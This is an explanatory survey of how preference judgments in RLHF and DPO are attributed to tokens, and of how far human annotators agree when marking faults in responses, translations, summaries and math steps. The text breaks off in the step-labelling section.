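# Where human judges locate the fault when they prefer one AI response over another

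## How one preference judgment is spread over a whole response

A preference judgment is a person's choice of the better of two AI responses to the same prompt. Companies that build chatbots collect thousands of these judgments and use them to train language models, the programs that write the responses, to produce responses more like the preferred ones. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model generates text one token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) at a time, based on the prompt and the text so far. Training makes some tokens more likely in their context and others less likely.

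The judge picks a whole response, but training assigns that judgment to particular parts of the text, which is called attribution. The fault is whatever in the losing response made the judge rank it lower. It may be a single wrong digit, an irritating first sentence, or nothing one could point to, and the record usually shows only which response won. In ordinary training, a formula does the attribution without any information from the judge about where the fault was.

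### How people record a preference

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preference judgments and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any response a numerical score. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. In current systems, this procedure is one of several training stages. Another stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum.

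For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 annotators compared pairs of responses, with three to five working independently on each pair. Each annotator chose a whole number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), excluding zero, or rejected the pair as invalid, and wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed best, dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart, and rounded the average. The resulting dataset has a single score for each of 40,476 pairs.

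Annotators' written reasons are not always used to train the model. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of reports and wrote one to three sentences on the main reason for each preference. The guidelines suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. The researchers used the written reasons only for auditing.

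Judges are somewhat inconsistent about which response they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and they picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. The sample is small, and how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user is a matter of taste. But random choices would match about half the time, so some judgments probably have no stable fault behind them.

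### From choices to a score

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 to which *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces the pairwise method. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on it. Rearranged so that the difference between the two scores shows, it reads:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

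Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to that prompt, and $e \approx 2.718$. The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The fraction equals $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

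To train the reward model, developers minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a larger adjustment when the loser currently scores higher.

This formula scores only whole responses. Developers also commonly reduce each comparison to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards the strength of the preference, so a −3 and a −1 count the same. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged. A dreadful response that loses and a decent one that loses to a slightly better response can therefore receive the same label.

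A reward model can still learn indirectly where the faults are. It processes every token, and if wrong sums appear more often in rejected responses than in preferred ones, training will lead it to give wrong sums lower scores. But this requires many pairs, and it depends on what else the rejected responses have in common.

### From the score to the tokens

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without a separate reward model. It scores a response by how much likelier the response has become than it was under a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

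$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the language model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, $y_t$ for token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, write out what one pair does to the parameters. With the sign turned so that it shows the direction in which training moves, the update is

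$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})\right]$$

A gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, is the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The number $m$ is the winner's current lead in score, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developers set. Everything in front of the bracket is a single number for the whole pair. At the start of training, $m$ is 0 and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so with $\beta = 0.1$ this number is 0.05. It multiplies the gradient of every token in both responses, including commas. Saini and colleagues found that 69 very common token types make up 55.1% of all response tokens in one widely used preference dataset.

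Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO* that equal multipliers do not produce equal changes. They give the size of a token's push on the model's raw output scores as $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 99% gets a push of 0.02, and one with a probability of 5% gets 1.9. The least probable tokens therefore get the largest pushes, whether or not the judge objected to them.

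Reinforcement learning takes another route. In the standard arrangement, which Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, set out before proposing rewards for sentences and smaller spans, the reward model's score arrives at the final token and every earlier token gets zero. (Developers usually add a small penalty at each token for drifting from the original model, which has nothing to do with the judge.) A value estimate then carries the score backward. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, state the common rule, generalized advantage estimation:

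$$A_t = \sum_{\ell=t}^{T} \lambda^{\ell-t}\left(r_\ell + V(s_{\ell+1}) - V(s_\ell)\right)$$

$A_t$ is the credit or blame for token $t$, and $T$ is the last token. $V(s_\ell)$ is the estimated final score given the text before token $\ell$, with $V$ set to zero once the response has ended, and $r_\ell$ is the reward at token $\ell$. According to *TPPO* (2026), when the reward is success or failure, a token's true credit is the change it makes in the chance of eventual success. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count toward a token's credit, with a change $k$ tokens ahead weighted by $\lambda^k$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five tokens, a reward of 0.8 at the end, estimates that climb from 0.5 to 0.7, and $\lambda = 0.95$. The last token gets 0.1 and the third gets 0.188, so the token where the reward arrives does not keep most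 of the credit.

How well this locates the fault depends on the value estimate, and Manvi and colleagues describe estimates from the standard training recipe as often noisy. Some newer methods drop the estimate. They sample a group of responses to one prompt, compare each response's score with the group's average, and assign the same result to every token in that response.

### The pens example

A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 5 pens. How many are left? Response A reads "I may be wrong, but 12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 5 = 91." Response B reads "12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 5 = 81." A careful judge prefers A because B's last step is wrong. A second judge skims the end, dislikes A's opening hedge (a phrase that expresses uncertainty), and prefers B.

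Attribution granularity is the size of the unit that receives the blame or credit. The table shows what changes with that size. "Gains" and "loses" show whether the judgment pushes a probability up or down, but the final probabilities also depend on everything else in training.

| Unit of feedback | Careful judge, for A | Skimming judge, for B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Every token of A gains, the hedge included. Every token of B loses, the correct 12 × 8 = 96 included. | Every token of B gains, 81 included. Every token of A loses, 91 included. |
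| Step (one line of the working) | B's last step loses. The other steps gain, and the hedge gains as part of A's first step. | If the judge marks down A's first step for its tone, the correct multiplication loses with it. |
| Span (any marked stretch of text) | "81" loses. Nothing else gets a push. | "I may be wrong, but" loses. Nothing else gets a push. |

If the training data contain both judgments, the two updates are equal and opposite at the start of DPO training, and the model learns nothing from the pair. Yet each judge noticed something real, and the two spans together describe a better response than either A or B, one with a plain opening and the answer 91.

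The hedge at the start of A is only five or six tokens long, but it makes the attribution less precise across the whole response. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that DPO's updates cancel on any text the two responses share before they first diverge. If A had opened plainly, the responses would have matched up to the last equals sign, and the whole update would have fallen on 91 versus 81 and whatever followed. With the hedge, they diverge at the first token. Every later token of A then has a different context from the matching token in B, so their updates no longer cancel exactly.

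Reinforcement learning on B alone spreads the blame differently. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the estimated chance of success stays at 0.9 until B reaches "81". With $\lambda = 0$, that token gets all the blame, −0.9. With $\lambda = 1$, every token gets −0.9. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the correct "96" in the first step still gets −0.63, because it is only seven tokens earlier if each number, word and symbol counts as one. A group method that samples B and three right responses gives every token of B −0.75.

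A model trained on whole-response labels may still learn to tell good tokens from bad. The phrase "12 × 8 = 96" will appear in many winning responses, and 81 as the answer to this problem in few, so the undeserved blame can average out. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence for this in *From r to Q*. They trained a small model with DPO on whole-summary preferences, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted two errors, changing a salary of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The trained model's token-by-token scores picked out the errors and barely changed elsewhere. They call this evidence qualitative, and it covers only a few examples with blatant mistakes. Dutulescu and colleagues weakened the penalty on tokens in losing responses where suppressing those tokens would work against the winner, and gained an average of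 0.97 points over standard DPO across 11 benchmarks. Some of the undeserved blame therefore seems to survive the averaging, though the gain is modest. Averaging also helps only when the tokens that aren't at fault appear about equally often in winning and losing responses. If careful answers tend to open with hedges, more data will not separate the effect of the hedges from the effect of the care.

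### Three questions that people run together

For a single judgment, the fault the judge reports, the cause of the judge's choice, and the part of the response that training penalizes can all be different. Suppose someone asks the skimming judge to mark what was wrong with A, and the judge, now looking for an error, hastily marks "91". The reported fault is the 91. The cause was the hedge, if the judge would have had no preference without it. DPO penalizes every token of A.

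Highlighted spans show where judges say the fault is. To learn what influenced their choice, an experimenter has to change the response and see whether the choice changes. The blame that training assigns follows from the formulas above, whatever the judge had in mind.

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training methods divide credit, warns against merging predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one quantity called "credit". The survey defines causal contribution as the change in outcome when one part of the text is replaced with a stated alternative and everything else is held fixed. This definition carries over to judges reasonably well, but the result may depend on the alternative. Deleting "I may be wrong, but" may give a different answer from replacing it with "Certainly!" Predictive value is weaker evidence of causal contribution than either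 experiment, since hedges could be common in losing responses merely because weaker models hedge more.

### Faults with no place in the text

Some faults cannot be highlighted in a response, and omissions are the clearest example. Wu and colleagues let annotators mark irrelevant or false spans, but allowed "incomplete information" only as a label on the entire output. Annotators gave that label to 75% of the examples, and had to mark sentences in the source passages to show what was missing.

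A judge may also find a response too long even though each sentence is fine, and any of several cuts would fix it. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) list length and format among the things that can sway quality judgments. Wang and colleagues told annotators to penalize responses in the wrong language, a fault that affects the whole response.

Sometimes a response is merely less good than its rival. If a third response to the pens question were just "91", a judge might well prefer one that shows the working, even though there would be nothing in "91" to mark. A whole-response label handles all these cases. If judges can mark only spans, they have to leave the response blank or mark something that was not the reason for the preference.

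### Measuring agreement about the place

Researchers who ask several judges where the fault lies need to measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent annotators give the same label. Raw percentages flatter when faults are rare. If two judges each mark one sentence in ten at random, they will agree on 82% of sentences, nearly all of them unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

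$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. In that case an observed 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Zhang's survey shows the gap in practice: two researchers agreed on 88.5% of 252 yes-or-no codings, while kappa for the six kinds of coding ran from .543 to .909. When both judges put every item in the same category, kappa is undefined, which happened in *PairPref* (2026) on 400 items with perfect agreement.

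A weighted kappa counts wide disagreements more heavily than narrow ones. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 on their scale from −3 to 3, but they calculated it after discarding outlying scores and pairs with large disagreements, so we can infer little from it about how far annotators agree before such cleaning. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with any number of judges and when some labels are missing.

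A common measure of agreement on spans is overlap, the number of tokens both judges marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked. Small differences in where a span starts or ends lower the overlap more when the span is short. If two judges mark the same words but one includes an extra word, the overlap drops from 1 to about 0.95 for a twenty-word span and to 0.5 for a one-word span. If one judge marks "81" and another marks "96 − 5 = 81", they have found the same mistake but share only one token out of five, so their overlap is 0.2. That is not much higher than the 0 that either would score against a judge who marked the multiplication instead.

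Counting by sentence reduces the problem. Wu and colleagues found low agreement on the exact boundaries of error spans, but two annotators agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error for 92% of sentences. However, this method locates errors less precisely, and in a single-sentence response like B, it can't show which part is at fault.

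## What judges highlight when asked to mark the fault, and how far they agree

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators read two long responses to the same query, highlight what they liked and disliked in each, give reasons, and choose a winner. The annotators agreed moderately well on the winner but hardly at all on which exact spans to highlight. Either they saw different faults, or they saw much the same faults and each marked only some of them. Evidence from translation, summarization and other fields where people mark errors suggests that both are partly right.

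### Highlights in pairs of responses

The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to write deliberately hard queries about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. The queries call for synthesis or judgment, such as designing a staff training program based on a restaurant review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote two responses to each query with the document in its prompt.

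In a pilot, three annotators marked 100 responses and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers turned these explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then used the checklist for the main task. In 277 responses they marked 1,303 disliked spans and only 145 liked ones, about 4.7 and 0.5 per response, and ticked an average of 3.8 reasons per span.

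The spans averaged 79 words, or several sentences, and totaled about 115,000 words. The instructions didn't specify a length. They told annotators to imagine directing someone else's attention to what they liked or disliked, so that the other person could check it quickly. An annotator could do that by marking a whole paragraph, even if only one phrase in it was bad.

The checklist of reasons for disliking a span includes factual errors, misrepresented sources, irrelevance, repetition, wordiness and unsuitable tone, but not hedging. The closest reasons are that the span "feels generic or incomplete", lacks useful detail or adds nothing. Uncertainty appears only among the reasons for liking a span, which include acknowledging a limitation or uncertainty, assessing how reliable the information is, and flagging a caveat. Annotators could also like a span for leading smoothly up to the answer,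 but no reason for disliking one concerns openings. The checklist grew out of the pilot annotators' own explanations, so hedges were probably not a common complaint about these responses. This evidence is weak, because an annotator who found a hedge irritating could have ticked "too wordy", and the researchers don't report how often annotators chose each reason.

All four annotators judged a shared set of 100 items. Their agreement on the winner, measured by Fleiss' kappa (the version for more than two judges), was 0.47. The researchers call agreement on exact spans and reasons "negligible" and give no number. An exact match is a strict test for spans of this length, since two annotators could share 75 words out of 79 and still count as disagreeing. The result doesn't show how often they picked the same paragraph.

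Annotators chose the winner last, after the instructions told them to think about their marks. Nobody asked them which span decided the comparison, and the researchers don't report how often the response with fewer disliked spans won. The marks therefore show only what annotators disliked in each response. A response may have lost because of any of the marked faults or because of something nobody marked.

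Annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair with the full procedure, 9% more than the 419 seconds they spent when they only chose a winner. The extra 36 seconds had to cover about ten spans, which leaves less than four seconds per span, including ticking almost four boxes. That is hardly enough time for all the marking, so marking probably replaced some of the rereading and weighing that choosing between two long responses requires anyway.

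### Rewriting the disliked spans

CH-Wang and colleagues used the marks to make training pairs. They gave Llama the original response, one annotator's marks and reasons, and the source document, and told it to fix the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. Each step produced a complete new version of the response, which was preferred over the version before it, so three disliked spans gave four versions and three training pairs. An automatic check on how much the text had changed rejected sequences that made several edits in one step, though the model could adjust the words around a span if the fix required it. Adjacent versions are identical up to the edit, so that shared text cancels out in DPO and the training signal starts at about the span the annotator disliked.

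The researchers trained Llama on several kinds of pairs. Four people then made 263 comparisons between the resulting models' responses to 40 new prompts. The table gives the models' Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo rating | 95% interval for the difference from the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
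| Ordinary pairs, winner against loser | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original against first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original against full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | top model |

The 169-point gap between stepwise edits and ordinary pairs means the top model should win about 73% of the time. The interval runs from 51% to 81%, so the advantage is probably real but could be tiny. An automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts and put the gap at 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291.

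The comparison has a design flaw, because only the model trained on edited pairs was first trained to imitate the finished rewrites. This probably matters little, since imitation alone left the rating at 1377, slightly below that of the untouched model. A bigger uncertainty is what caused the gain. The rewrites contain text that may be better than either original response, whereas an ordinary pair only offers a choice between two first drafts. The researchers did not test a version in which the model revised its responses without human marks. Full rewrites, which change several places at once, also did almost as well as stepwise edits, and the 22-point difference is well within chance. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for revising responses in light of human comments, but it is little evidence on whether training requires the exact location of each fault.

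Training with standard DPO sometimes collapsed on the stepwise pairs. The winner's lead can grow while both versions become less likely, as long as the loser falls faster. When the two versions share nearly all their text, making one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. The researchers tried four training formulas and kept whichever did best on separate validation data. They ended up using DPO for ordinary pairs and APO-down, one of the formulas that other researchers designed for very similar pairs, for edited pairs. They also raise the more basic concern that a half-edited response may be inconsistent in style or aims, and so worse than the version before it, even though the training pair labels it better.

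These findings all come from one model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies now deploy, and from four annotators judging answers based on documents. CH-Wang and colleagues expect advice, tutoring or code to need different checklists.

### Missed faults and different faults

CH-Wang and colleagues argue that negligible agreement on spans doesn't mean the annotators contradicted each other. Nobody asked them to mark every fault, and they might well have accepted one another's marks if shown them. The researchers treat the variation as information about the range of human preferences.

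Simple arithmetic shows that this is possible. Suppose two annotators would accept exactly the same faults in a response, and each marks any given fault with probability $q$, independently of the other. The share of marked faults that both have marked is then about

$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}$$

Two annotators can agree completely about what is wrong and still produce marks that look unrelated. If each marks half the faults at random, the overlap is about 0.33, and if each marks a quarter, it is about 0.14. Annotators with different standards can also produce these numbers. When an annotator leaves a passage unmarked, they may have thought it was fine, thought it seemed bad but wasn't worth marking, or only skimmed it.

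To decide between these readings, researchers could wait some weeks and then show the annotators a mixture of passages from the same responses, including their own earlier marks, other annotators' marks, and unmarked passages of similar length. Each annotator would say whether anything is wrong with each passage, without knowing who, if anyone, had marked it. If annotators mostly omit faults they would endorse, they should accept other people's marks about as often as their own, but much less often if their standards differ. The unmarked passages are needed because people asked what is wrong with a passage will often find something. Researchers could also ask whether fixing the passage would change the annotator's choice of winner, since an annotator can agree that a sentence is wordy without having ranked the response lower for it.

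Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, ran a rough version of part of this test. They hired crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task to mark errors in short texts that language models had written from weather, phone and football data. The researchers then graded 108 of the marks and judged 49 (45%) correct, 4 partly correct, 17 in the wrong category, 31 (29%) incorrect and 7 undecidable. If only the location matters, the partly correct and miscategorized marks also count, which raises the acceptable share to about 65%. The incorrect marks pointed at something the grader did not consider an error, and these were mostly questions of accuracy, where opinions should differ less than they do about style. Only one researcher graded each mark, and the test had no unmarked passages for comparison.

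The same study also found evidence that human annotators had left a good deal of faulty text unmarked. Kasner and colleagues had language models mark the errors too, and graded a sample of those marks without knowing which model had made them. The marks they judged correct had a character overlap of only 51% with the human annotators' marks, or 24% if the error category also had to match.

That study mainly tested whether models could replace human annotators. The strongest models it tested, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, date from around the start of 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. On the data-based texts, they mostly agreed with crowdworkers as well as crowdworkers agreed with each other, and o3-mini cost $3.60 per thousand texts, against about $500 for people. The researchers judged 49.5% of the models' marks correct across this task and a second one, which involved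 marking propaganda techniques in news articles. The propaganda task was harder for the models. Agreement on it was measured with gamma, which matches up two sets of spans and gives 1 for perfect agreement. Expert annotators scored 0.31 with each other, while the best model scored 0.16 against the experts. More than half of the human marks have something wrong with them, so matching human annotators is a low standard.

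### What translators mark

People who evaluate machine translation have marked errors in text for much longer. Their most detailed scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Trained experts mark each error, assign it a category such as mistranslation or word order, and rate it as major or minor. A formula then computes the score, usually subtracting 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

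*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler scheme, ESA. Annotators mark errors as major or minor, without categories, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. The researchers tested it on English-to-German translations from 12 systems and one human translator. A group of bilingual annotators and a group of translators each used ESA, and a group of experts used MQM. An earlier set of expert MQM annotations of the same translations served as the reference.

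The groups differed widely in how many errors they marked. The two ESA groups averaged 0.45 and 1.00 errors per passage. The new MQM group averaged 0.53 and the earlier one 3.37, more than six times as many with the same scheme on the same text. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the groups of annotators. The earlier MQM experts' marks overlapped 93% of the marks from one of the ESA groups, while that group's marks overlapped only 29% of the experts'. This is roughly what one would expect if the ESA group marked a subset of the same errors, though the measure is generous, because a single shared character counts as a match and a group that marks more will overlap more of the other's marks by chance.

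Annotators also repeated their work after two months. An MQM expert's new marks overlapped at all with that expert's earlier ones in only 29% of cases, and in only 8.4% if severity and detailed category also had to match. Different MQM groups overlapped in 50% of cases, but the earlier group's much larger number of marks inflates this figure. Because annotators often can't reproduce their own marks, much of the disagreement between them probably reflects unstable marking rather than fixed differences in taste.

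ESA took a median of 29 seconds per passage, against 38 for MQM. Scores from different groups also correlated more strongly under ESA (0.48) than under MQM (0.28), but that comparison is biased toward ESA because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order. When the same annotators repeated their work, ESA did better on ordinary correlation (0.40 against 0.19) but worse on agreement in ranking (0.15 against 0.21).

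Annotators mark errors in the translation, but omitted text doesn't appear there, so ESA includes a special tag for omissions. Annotators can still disagree about omissions when they have a label for them. In *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018) had two annotators apply MQM to English sentences translated into Croatian. The annotators agreed less on whether a sentence contained an omission (kappa 0.37) than on whether it contained a mistranslation (kappa 0.53).

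ESA's most important result for locating faults comes from errors the researchers planted. They replaced part of a translation with random words, so that a sentence might end in "squirrels tense", and had each annotator rate both the original and the damaged version among other passages. ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower in 86% of cases, and the average score dropped from 79.5 to 52.6. But they marked the damage in only 56% of cases, so in at least 30% an annotator gave the damaged version a lower score without marking the damage. Some of those lower scores must be chance, since a person's ratings vary anyway, but the large average drop suggests that annotators often noticed nonsense and penalized it without highlighting it. MQM annotators, whose scores depend entirely on their marks, marked the damage in 76% of cases.

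This helps explain why scores based on the marked spans alone were worse than the overall ratings. When the researchers applied the MQM formula to the ESA marks, agreement with the earlier experts' passage scores (measured by rank correlation) fell from 0.227 to 0.170 in one group and from 0.250 to 0.236 in the other. It fell even though the earlier experts' scores also came from marked errors, apparently because the overall rating reflected faults that the annotators had seen but not marked. The formula also causes problems because it counts one grammatical mistake twice if an annotator marks it in two places, and it penalizes long passages for having more room for errors.

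Judges may also agree less about faults as the text improves. Klubička and colleagues compared two older types of translation system with a neural one. Kappa for whether a sentence contained any error was 0.80 for the weakest system and 0.51 for the neural one, whose output was far more fluent. They suspect that the remaining errors were more debatable. The comparison is imperfect because kappa also varies with how common errors are, but it gives some reason to expect less agreement about a current chatbot's faults than about an old translation program's.

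### Fixed units and free spans

Annotators who agree on an error may still mark different words. Klubička and colleagues describe a Croatian sentence in which both annotators found the same word-order error but highlighted different parts of it. One proposed explanation is that annotators have different corrections in mind. If a word is in the wrong position, one person may mark the word and another the phrase it should have followed. Because annotators can differ in this way, the researchers counted agreement by sentence. Their kappa for specific types of error was 0.51, compared with 0.25 to 0.34 in an earlier MQM study that counted by token. They warn against reading too much into the comparison. Their annotators had also sometimes discussed difficult sentences with each other.

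Al Sikaiti and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, show the same difficulty in academic prose. Four annotators marked problems in the parts of research papers that discuss earlier work. In one sentence, two marked only "In contrast to most prior work" as a claim without a citation, while the other two marked the entire sentence. All four found the same problem, but the shorter span covers 6 of the 21 words, an overlap of 0.29. The researchers require an overlap of at least 0.5 when they score a computer model's spans against human ones, so these two spans would not count as a match.

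Agreement also depended on the kind of problem. Across ten shared documents, average token-level kappa was 0.83 for citation formatting, where the fault has obvious edges, 0.40 for unsupported claims, and 0.33 for poor coherence, which annotators were told to mark over several sentences or a paragraph. When the researchers counted overlapping spans instead, coherence had the highest agreement, at 0.69, because annotators often found the same region even when they drew its boundaries differently.

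Researchers can instead fix the units in advance. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) split long summaries into clauses of about ten words and asked three annotators whether the source document supported each one. A summary's score was the share of supported clauses. Other annotators rated each summary as a whole. With clause judgments instead of whole-summary ratings, the typical spread between annotators (the standard deviation, on a 100-point scale) fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of short stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical papers.

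The scores do agree more closely, as Krishna and colleagues say, but this doesn't show that annotators agreed on where the errors were. Two annotators who each reject five of twenty clauses both give a score of 75, even if they rejected none of the same clauses. Averaging makes scores look stable even when the marks are random. If three annotators rejected clauses at random, with a one-in-five chance for each clause, their scores for a twenty-clause summary would have a spread of around 7 points, about what the researchers observed.

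A smaller experiment in the same work gives better evidence about where judges locate faults. The researchers altered 50 clauses by swapping names or adding negations and left another 50 unchanged. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Planted errors are probably easier to recognize than natural ones, and a contradiction with a source is easier to judge than a matter of taste. Still, agreement was far higher than any reported when judges freely highlight text they dislike.

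Fixed units help because annotators must answer for every unit, so a blank no longer has three possible meanings, and because everyone uses the same boundaries. This fits the 92% agreement Wu and colleagues found on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and the high agreement on the first wrong step in mathematical solutions. Fixed units also make agreement easier to measure. Kasner and colleagues point out that kappa needs a fixed set of units to compare, and freely drawn spans differ in number and position.

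Fixed units have drawbacks too. An annotator who must judge every clause will report faults that would never have affected a preference. Krishna and colleagues also gave each clause equal weight, so a wrong minor detail counts as much as a wrong ending. A problem in how paragraphs relate to each other can't be assigned to any single clause.

Much of the disagreement over free spans seems to disappear when annotators start from the same reason. *LITEX* (2025) examines a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In 201 cases, two annotators received the decision and a written explanation, then highlighted the words that supported it. The average overlap between their highlights was 0.889, compared with 0.659 and 0.712 for their overlap with the highlights in the original dataset. The sentence pairs average only 21 words, which leaves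 little room to differ, so overlap would probably be lower on a long chatbot response.

Judges who highlight the same words can still have different complaints about them. In an example from *LITEX*, two people highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top" to explain the same decision. One reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Of 1,002 sentence pairs, 613 had explanations of more than one type, even though everyone had given the same answer. Similarly, two judges could both highlight "I may be wrong, but" when one finds it wordy and the other thinks it makes the answer look unreliable. Training on the shared span would make those words less likely in either case, but a developer deciding what to replace them with would need the judges' reasons, assuming the judges report them accurately.

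### Whether marking changes the verdict

Kocmi and colleagues claim that marking errors first "primes" annotators to score more accurately, because they have the errors in front of them when they choose a number. Their evidence is a comparison with an older method in which raters give only an overall score. Those scores had a rank correlation of 0.209 with the earlier experts' passage scores, compared with 0.227 and 0.250 for the two ESA groups. ESA's ranking of whole translation systems was also much closer to the experts' ranking. But the older scores came from a different project with different raters, so the improvement could be due to the raters rather than the marking.

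The method did affect how the human translation ranked. The experts who marked errors with MQM clearly ranked it first, while the raters who gave only overall scores placed it in a second group. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that overall scores are more sensitive to fluency and style, which made up 60% of the errors the experts found in the human translation. If they are right, asking people to mark errors changes how much weight they give different faults, as well as how carefully they read. In the summarization study, by contrast, clause-by-clause judgments and whole-summary ratings put the systems in the same order and differed only in the spread of the scores.

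Evidence from web search is consistent with the priming claim. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers to rate how relevant web pages were to a search, and required them to support each rating with an excerpt from the page. The journal version, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), reports that experienced workers took almost no extra time, which matches the 9% that CH-Wang and colleagues measured. Based on more than 10,000 judgments, it also reports that ratings with excerpts were more reliable, so the requirement changed at least some ratings. It may have done so mainly by forcing careless workers to read the page, in which case it would make less difference to a judge who was already paying attention.

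The skimming judge in the pens example shows how marking could reverse a preference. This judge chose response B because A opened with a hedge. If the judge had to mark errors in both responses before choosing, they might notice the 81 in B and switch to A, which would be an improvement. But suppose one response has a small factual slip and the other leaves out half of what the user asked for. The slip is easier to mark than the omission, so a judge who marks first might give the slip too much weight.

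To measure whether marking faults changes which response judges prefer, researchers would have to randomly assign judges to choose without marking, choose and then mark, or mark and then choose, all on the same pairs of responses. CH-Wang and colleagues timed annotators with and without marking, but did not report whether their choices differed between the two conditions.

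## Step labels in mathematics: finding the first wrong step

A worked solution to a mathematics problem already comes in steps, usually one per line, so annotators don't have to decide where a fault begins and ends. Most of the problems have a known answer, and each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. The question is also narrower. The two judges in the pens example prefer different responses, but if asked for the first wrong step, both should mark "96 − 5 = 81" in B, because a hedge isn't a wrong step. Annotators agree far more on this task than when they highlight spans freely, partly because it leaves out the complaints that people disagree about.

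### Marking the first major mistake

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compares feedback on only the final answer (outcome supervision) with feedback on each step (process supervision). The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

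To choose annotators, the researchers gave each candidate four solutions in which three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to get at least three right, and only 21 of 91 did. In the main task, annotators saw the problem, a correct reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it expressed something incorrect, or if reaching the right answer required undoing it. The second condition covers steps with correct arithmetic that commit the solution to the wrong approach. The researchers then labeled every step before the marked one correct, and the marked step and all later steps incorrect.

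The researchers originally also asked annotators to correct the wrong step, but found this task hard to specify. Some corrections followed the reference solution too closely when the model had taken a different but valid route.

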